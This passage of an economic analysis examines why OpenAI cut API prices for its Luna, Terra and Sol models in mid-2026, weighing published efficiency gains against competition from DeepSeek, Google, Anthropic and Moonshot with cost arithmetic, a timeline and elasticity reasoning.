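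Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was more open about competition before the cuts. On 14 July he wrote that Sol was already half the price of Fable 5, an American rival's model, and that OpenAI would be "happy to deliver at one-quarter of the price" (Chang, 2026, *Sam Altman signals OpenAI price war*). Charging a quarter of Fable 5's price would have cut Sol's input price by 50%, to $2.50, and its output price by 58%, to $12.50. The South China Morning Post, which published Chang's article, overstated this as a possible 75% cut to OpenAI's flagship.

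### How OpenAI made its models cheaper to run

OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026), published the day before the cuts, describes how the company got more tokens out of the same chips. The cost of a token is roughly the hourly cost of the hardware divided by the number of tokens it produces per hour, so doubling the output of the same chips halves the cost of each token.

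One improvement was in load balancing, which spreads requests so that some chips don't sit idle while others have a queue. OpenAI first chooses a group of machines for each request, based on location, free capacity and chip type. Within that group, it picks a copy of the model based on how busy each copy is, how long the text is and whether a machine already has part of the text cached. It then divides the computation among the chips that run that copy. OpenAI used Sol to study real traffic, find imbalances that engineers had missed and test new routing rules. It said the changes "dramatically reduced" costs but did not give a figure.

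OpenAI also rewrote its kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's arithmetic on a graphics chip (GPU). A GPU can waste time waiting for data from memory or for another step to finish. Sol looked for calculations that the system could do in advance, skip or run at the same time, and then rewrote the code. This and other kernel improvements reduced the total cost of serving the model by 20%.

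The third improvement was to speculative decoding, the technique behind DeepSeek's DSpark. A large model normally runs once for every token it writes. With speculative decoding, a smaller draft model guesses several tokens ahead, and the large model checks them all in one run. When the guesses are right, the large model produces several tokens for little more than the cost of one. Sol ran hundreds of experiments on the design of its own draft model, which made token generation more than 15% more efficient.

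OpenAI also improved the software around its models in Codex and ChatGPT Work. For example, it limits the output of most tools to 10,000 tokens and adds new text only at the end of a conversation, so that the earlier part stays cached. These changes reduce the number of tokens a job needs in OpenAI's own products, but they do not make a token cheaper to produce for an API customer who uses other software.

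### Comparing the savings with the cuts

The two published figures can be combined if the savings are completely separate. The kernel work reduces the cost to 80% of its earlier level, and 15% more tokens from the same hardware divides that by 1.15:

new cost = 0.80 / 1.15 ≈ 0.70 of the old cost

The total saving is about 30%. It would be smaller if the two gains overlapped, and speculative decoding helps only with output, not with reading input.

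A 30% saving more than covers Terra's 20% price cut. For Luna's cost to fall by 80%, load balancing and any other unpublished improvements would have had to cut the remaining cost by another 71%. That is possible, but the company would have had every reason to publish such a saving alongside the 20% and 15% figures.

OpenAI could also have accepted a lower profit on each token. If Luna's running cost fell by 30%, the new price would still cover it as long as the launch price was at least about three and a half times the original running cost. With a margin that wide, OpenAI could have charged much less from the start, so the engineering work does not explain why it waited until the end of July to cut the price. If the margin was narrower and there were no large unpublished savings, OpenAI was selling Luna at a loss after the cut.

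The published figures also come from work on Sol, whose price did not change that day. Luna is a smaller model and may have benefited more or less than Sol did from the same techniques. On 29 July, OpenAI said its efficiency work allowed it to sell Luna for 80% less than Sol. A day later, it cited the same work to explain a price 96% below Sol's.

The August discount on Sol, 20% on input and a third on output, was about as large as the published savings could pay for. But it was set to last three months, and savings from better software would continue after that, so the discount looks more like a response to competitors.

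Hardware costs, however, were rising. Zhang reported in May that Amazon, Microsoft and some large Chinese cloud companies had raised API prices by as much as 463% because of rising computing costs. The price of the fast memory used in AI chips had increased more than sixfold in six months. Software can lower the cost of a token even while chips become more expensive, which Martindale overlooked in arguing that AI had not suddenly become cheaper to run. But rising hardware costs would have offset part of the saving. If OpenAI's hardware had become 10% more expensive, for example, its 30% saving would have shrunk to about 23%.

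### The order of events

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 May | DeepSeek makes its 75% discount on V4-Pro permanent |
| 10–11 June | News reports say OpenAI is considering large price cuts |
| 26 June | OpenAI announces Luna at $1/$6 |
| 8 July | SpaceXAI releases Grok 4.5 at $2/$6 |
| 14 July | Altman says OpenAI could charge a quarter of Fable 5's price |
| By 18 July | Moonshot releases Kimi K3 at $3/$15 |
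| 21 July | Google releases Gemini 3.6 Flash at $1.50/$7.50 |
| 24 July | Anthropic releases Opus 5 at $5/$25 |
| 30 July | OpenAI cuts Luna by 80% and Terra by 20% |
| 31 July | DeepSeek releases an improved V4-Flash |
| 6 August | DeepSeek warns of a "significant" price increase |
| 10 August | Anthropic cancels the increase on Sonnet 5 |
| 13 August | DeepSeek publishes its new prices |
| 21 August | OpenAI discounts Sol until at least 21 November |

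Axios' *DeepSeek's new bargain model accelerates AI's race to zero* (2026) described July as the start of a full-scale price war, with Kimi K3 and other Chinese models "bearing down on the U.S. market". The dates only partly support this. Grok 4.5 came out before Kimi K3. Google and Anthropic released their models too soon after Kimi K3 to have developed them in response, though they could have adjusted the prices. OpenAI cut its prices at least 12 days after Kimi K3's release, which was enough time to have done so in response.

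DeepSeek released its improved V4-Flash the day after OpenAI cut Luna's price, so the new model's success cannot have caused the cut. OpenAI may have anticipated the release, however, because DeepSeek had said in June that it expected to release the full version of V4 in mid-July.

The timing suggests that Anthropic was responding to OpenAI when it cancelled the price increase for Sonnet 5. It did so four days after DeepSeek's warning, which would have been a reason to go ahead with the increase if Anthropic had been watching mainly DeepSeek. Terra was a more immediate problem, because at $3/$15 Sonnet 5 would have cost 50% more for input and 25% more for output. Chinese competition may still have had an indirect effect, if it was part of the reason for OpenAI's cuts.

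OpenAI discounted Sol four weeks after Anthropic released Opus 5. The discount made Sol cheaper than Opus 5 on all but very long prompts, but Moonshot's Kimi K3 still cost less than either. The timing and prices fit a response to Anthropic better than a response to Moonshot, though Reuters mentioned both Anthropic and Chinese models.

### The June reports

OpenAI was considering price cuts before Kimi K3 was released. *OpenAI considers drastic price cuts, anticipating war for users with Anthropic* (Christy, 2026) cites a 10 June Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI might cut prices drastically to win customers from Anthropic. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Weighs Significant Price Cuts in Rivalry With Anthropic* (2026) reported on 11 June that OpenAI expected Anthropic to cut prices and was considering cutting its own if Anthropic did. The discussions were at an early stage, and OpenAI had not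 made a decision.

These reports are good evidence of competition between US companies. They came out about a month before Kimi K3, so that model cannot be what first made OpenAI consider lower prices.

Chinese competition in general remains a possible cause, because DeepSeek had already cut the price of V4-Pro in May. Techzine's *DeepSeek puts downward pressure on OpenAI, Anthropic and Google pricing* described that cut as adding to the pressure on all three US companies. OODA Loop's *The AI price war is here piling pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic* summarises another Wall Street Journal report from June, which described tools that send routine work to cheap models, including those from Alibaba and DeepSeek, and use ChatGPT or Claude only for harder tasks.

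The June plans also do not explain the size of the Luna cut. OpenAI announced Luna at $1/$6 two weeks after the reports and kept that price when it opened the model to everyone in July, which would have been odd if it had already settled on $0.20/$1.20. Anthropic had not cut any list prices by 30 July, so the condition that Bloomberg's sources described had not been met. OpenAI probably decided in July how far to cut, for reasons that the June reports could not have covered.

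### Complaints about bills

Customers were already objecting to their bills in June. Altman called AI costs "a huge issue" for corporate clients, and Uber had used up its full-year AI budget, according to Entrepreneur's *A Price War Is Brewing Between OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Gold, the analyst AFP interviewed, said companies objected to spending twice an employee's annual salary on AI. The Standard's *OpenAI slashes prices of smaller models amid rising AI spending scrutiny* treated this resistance as the main reason US developers were rethinking their prices.

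This explains the timing fairly well, but not why OpenAI made its largest cut to Luna. Large bills come mainly from agents that run on expensive models such as Opus and Sol. A company that spends most of its budget on Sol gains little from a cheaper Luna unless it moves work from Sol to Luna.

OpenAI may have wanted customers to do that. Sarah Friar, its chief financial officer, followed the cuts with a blog post urging customers to consider how much intelligence each job needs, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI cuts price of GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Terra*. A very cheap Luna let customers save money without leaving OpenAI. But OpenAI would have had less reason to cut the price so much if customers had no alternative, so it is hard to separate the effect of their resistance to bills from the effect of competition.

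### Why the cheapest model fell most

How much a company can charge depends on how easily its customers can replace what it sells. Economists measure this with the price elasticity of demand, *e*, which is the percentage of sales a company loses when it raises its price by 1%. In the simplest model, a company makes the most profit when

price = running cost × *e* / (*e* − 1)

as long as *e* is greater than 1. If a model has only distant substitutes and *e* is 1.5, the best price is three times the running cost. If a close substitute appears and *e* rises to 5, the best price is only 1.25 times the running cost. The price falls by 58% even though the running cost has not changed.

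Luna had many more substitutes than Sol. It was meant for simple work in bulk, such as sorting customer messages, which a range of models can do. Sol handled difficult programming and research, where a weaker model's mistakes can cost more than its lower price saves. Sunil (2026), in *Chinese AI advances create ‘death zone’ for US rivals*, summarised a Bloomberg report that similarly argued that developers now had to be either cheaper than DeepSeek or better.

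The deep cut to Luna and the unchanged list price of Sol therefore fit Chinese competition.

Competition among US companies would produce much the same pattern, because they also sold cheap models. Rolfes compared US output prices on 17 July and found that Muse Spark 1.1, Luna and Grok 4.5 cost $4.25 to $6, far below Opus 4.8 at $25. Google's Flash-Lite models cost even less. The table shows the cut to Luna's launch price that OpenAI needed to match each alternative on 30 July, for a job with 200,000 tokens of uncached input and 20,000 of output.

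| Model | Price | Cost of the job | Cut needed to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luna at launch | $1/$6 | $0.320 | |
| Anthropic Haiku 4.5 | $1/$5 | $0.300 | 6% |
| Google Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | $0.30/$2.50 | $0.110 | 66% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $0.435/$0.87 | $0.104 | 67% |
| Google Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | $0.25/$1.50 | $0.080 | 75% |
| Luna after the cut | $0.20/$1.20 | $0.064 | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | $0.14/$0.28 | $0.034 | About 90% |

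Competition from Anthropic cannot explain the size of the cut, because a reduction of less than 10% would have made Luna cheaper than Haiku. Only Google and DeepSeek had prices low enough to justify a cut close to 80%.

Luna's price cut may have been a response to Google, since its new input and output prices were both exactly 20% below those of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Willison noticed on the day of the cut that Luna had become cheaper than Flash-Lite. The case that the cut was a response to DeepSeek is strongest for agents. The cost of the long agent session described earlier fell from $31 to $6.20 on Luna, just below the $6.42 it cost on DeepSeek's V4-Pro at the time. Either match could be a coincidence, since Luna's price was cut by a round 80%.

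A chart that OpenAI published makes it somewhat more likely that competition from DeepSeek caused the price cut. It plots the quality of several models against their cost per task, and Woolf points out that Luna would have lost to V4-Pro without the cut. OpenAI evidently wanted customers to compare the two. But companies make such charts to promote their decisions, so the chart does not prove that V4-Pro was the reason for the cut.

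Neither rival's price explains why OpenAI cut prices when it did. Google was already selling 3.1 Flash-Lite, and V4-Pro had cost the same since May, so OpenAI knew both prices when it launched Luna at $1/$6. By the end of July, OpenAI also had three weeks of sales figures, had seen the reaction to Kimi K3 and could expect a better V4-Flash at any time. Disappointing early sales of Luna would explain the timing, but OpenAI has not published the figures.

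Kimi K3 itself put little direct pressure on OpenAI's cheaper models. Martindale noted that Terra's new price undercut Kimi K3, but even before the cut, Terra cost less for input and the same for output. Kimi K3's main effect was probably on expectations, because it came close to the best US models only weeks after their release. Poe Zhao, a technology analyst in Beijing whom Sunil quotes, said China now seemed to have a repeatable way of producing such models. If US developers agreed, they had to set prices with the next Chinese release in mind.

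### DeepSeek's price increase

DeepSeek announced its price increase a week after OpenAI cut Luna's price. This is the most serious objection to the claim that Chinese competition caused the cuts, because a competitor's price increase would normally make it easier for others to raise theirs. Semafor's *DeepSeek warns of price increase* (2026) noted that DeepSeek had started a global price war and might now be moving toward higher prices.

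The objection does not apply to Luna and Terra, since OpenAI cut their prices before the announcement. It could apply to later decisions, but buyers compare how much models cost, not whether their prices are rising or falling. The job in the table would have cost $0.90 on Sonnet 5 at the planned price of $3/$15. On V4-Pro, it cost $0.10 before the increase, or 88% less, and $0.34 at peak hours afterwards, still 62% less.

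TechCentral.ie's *DeepSeek announces steep price increase due to rising demand* (2026) attributed the increase to demand and reported that the new V4-Flash had become the fastest-growing model ever by token usage. A company that raises prices because it has too many customers is still a strong competitor, and other hosts of V4-Flash could serve the customers DeepSeek lacked the capacity to serve.

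The objection is stronger against the idea that Chinese competition caused all of the summer's price cuts. DeepSeek's prices were at their highest from mid-August to 10 September, and V4-Flash cost more than Luna at peak hours. US developers still kept cutting prices, with OpenAI discounting Sol and Anthropic lowering the price of cached input on its flagship. DeepSeek had no model of similar quality to either, so competition between the two US companies better explains those cuts.

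### Rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic

That rivalry became easier to see on 22 September, when OpenAI and Anthropic released cheaper models within hours of each other. Ramp's economist Ara Kharazian told Nolan that the two were in a price war that was making it harder for them to profit from AI. Ramp's data are good for tracking competition between OpenAI and Anthropic but would miss many of the independent developers who switched to DeepSeek.

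Woolf put the two companies' announcements in order and also found a clear tit-for-tat, but doubted that this alone could produce an 80% cut. Woolf pointed to how easily programmers could switch between models that were good enough for the same work. The comparison with Haiku supports this doubt.

Jiang (2026) reported in *AI for less* that analysts saw the June price war within China as a "land grab". US developers therefore faced prices that Chinese companies had set largely to compete with one another.

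### Evidence that could separate the explanations

OpenAI's profit margin on Luna would be the most useful figure. If the margin was the same in August as in early July, running costs fell by about 80%, and OpenAI's explanation is correct. If it collapsed, OpenAI gave up profit to win or keep customers. A prospectus for OpenAI's stock listing might show the margin for its whole API business, though probably not for a single model. A figure for the load-balancing savings on Luna would also help.

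Records from services that offer many companies' models, such as OpenRouter and Vercel, could show where customers went when they stopped using OpenAI's small models in June and July. If most moved to DeepSeek, Chinese competition was the more important pressure, but if most moved to Flash-Lite, competition from Google was more important.

Negotiated discounts could provide a more direct test. OpenAI's list prices are the same for everyone, but some large customers cannot use Chinese models because of security rules or government contracts. If these customers received smaller discounts than similar customers who could switch, the difference would roughly measure how much Chinese competition saved buyers.

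US restrictions on Chinese models would test whether Chinese competition explains price cuts across the whole market. If prices for small US models then stopped falling while flagship prices kept dropping, Chinese competition had probably been holding down small-model prices. If small models kept getting cheaper at the same rate, competition among US companies and lower running costs would be enough to explain the decline.
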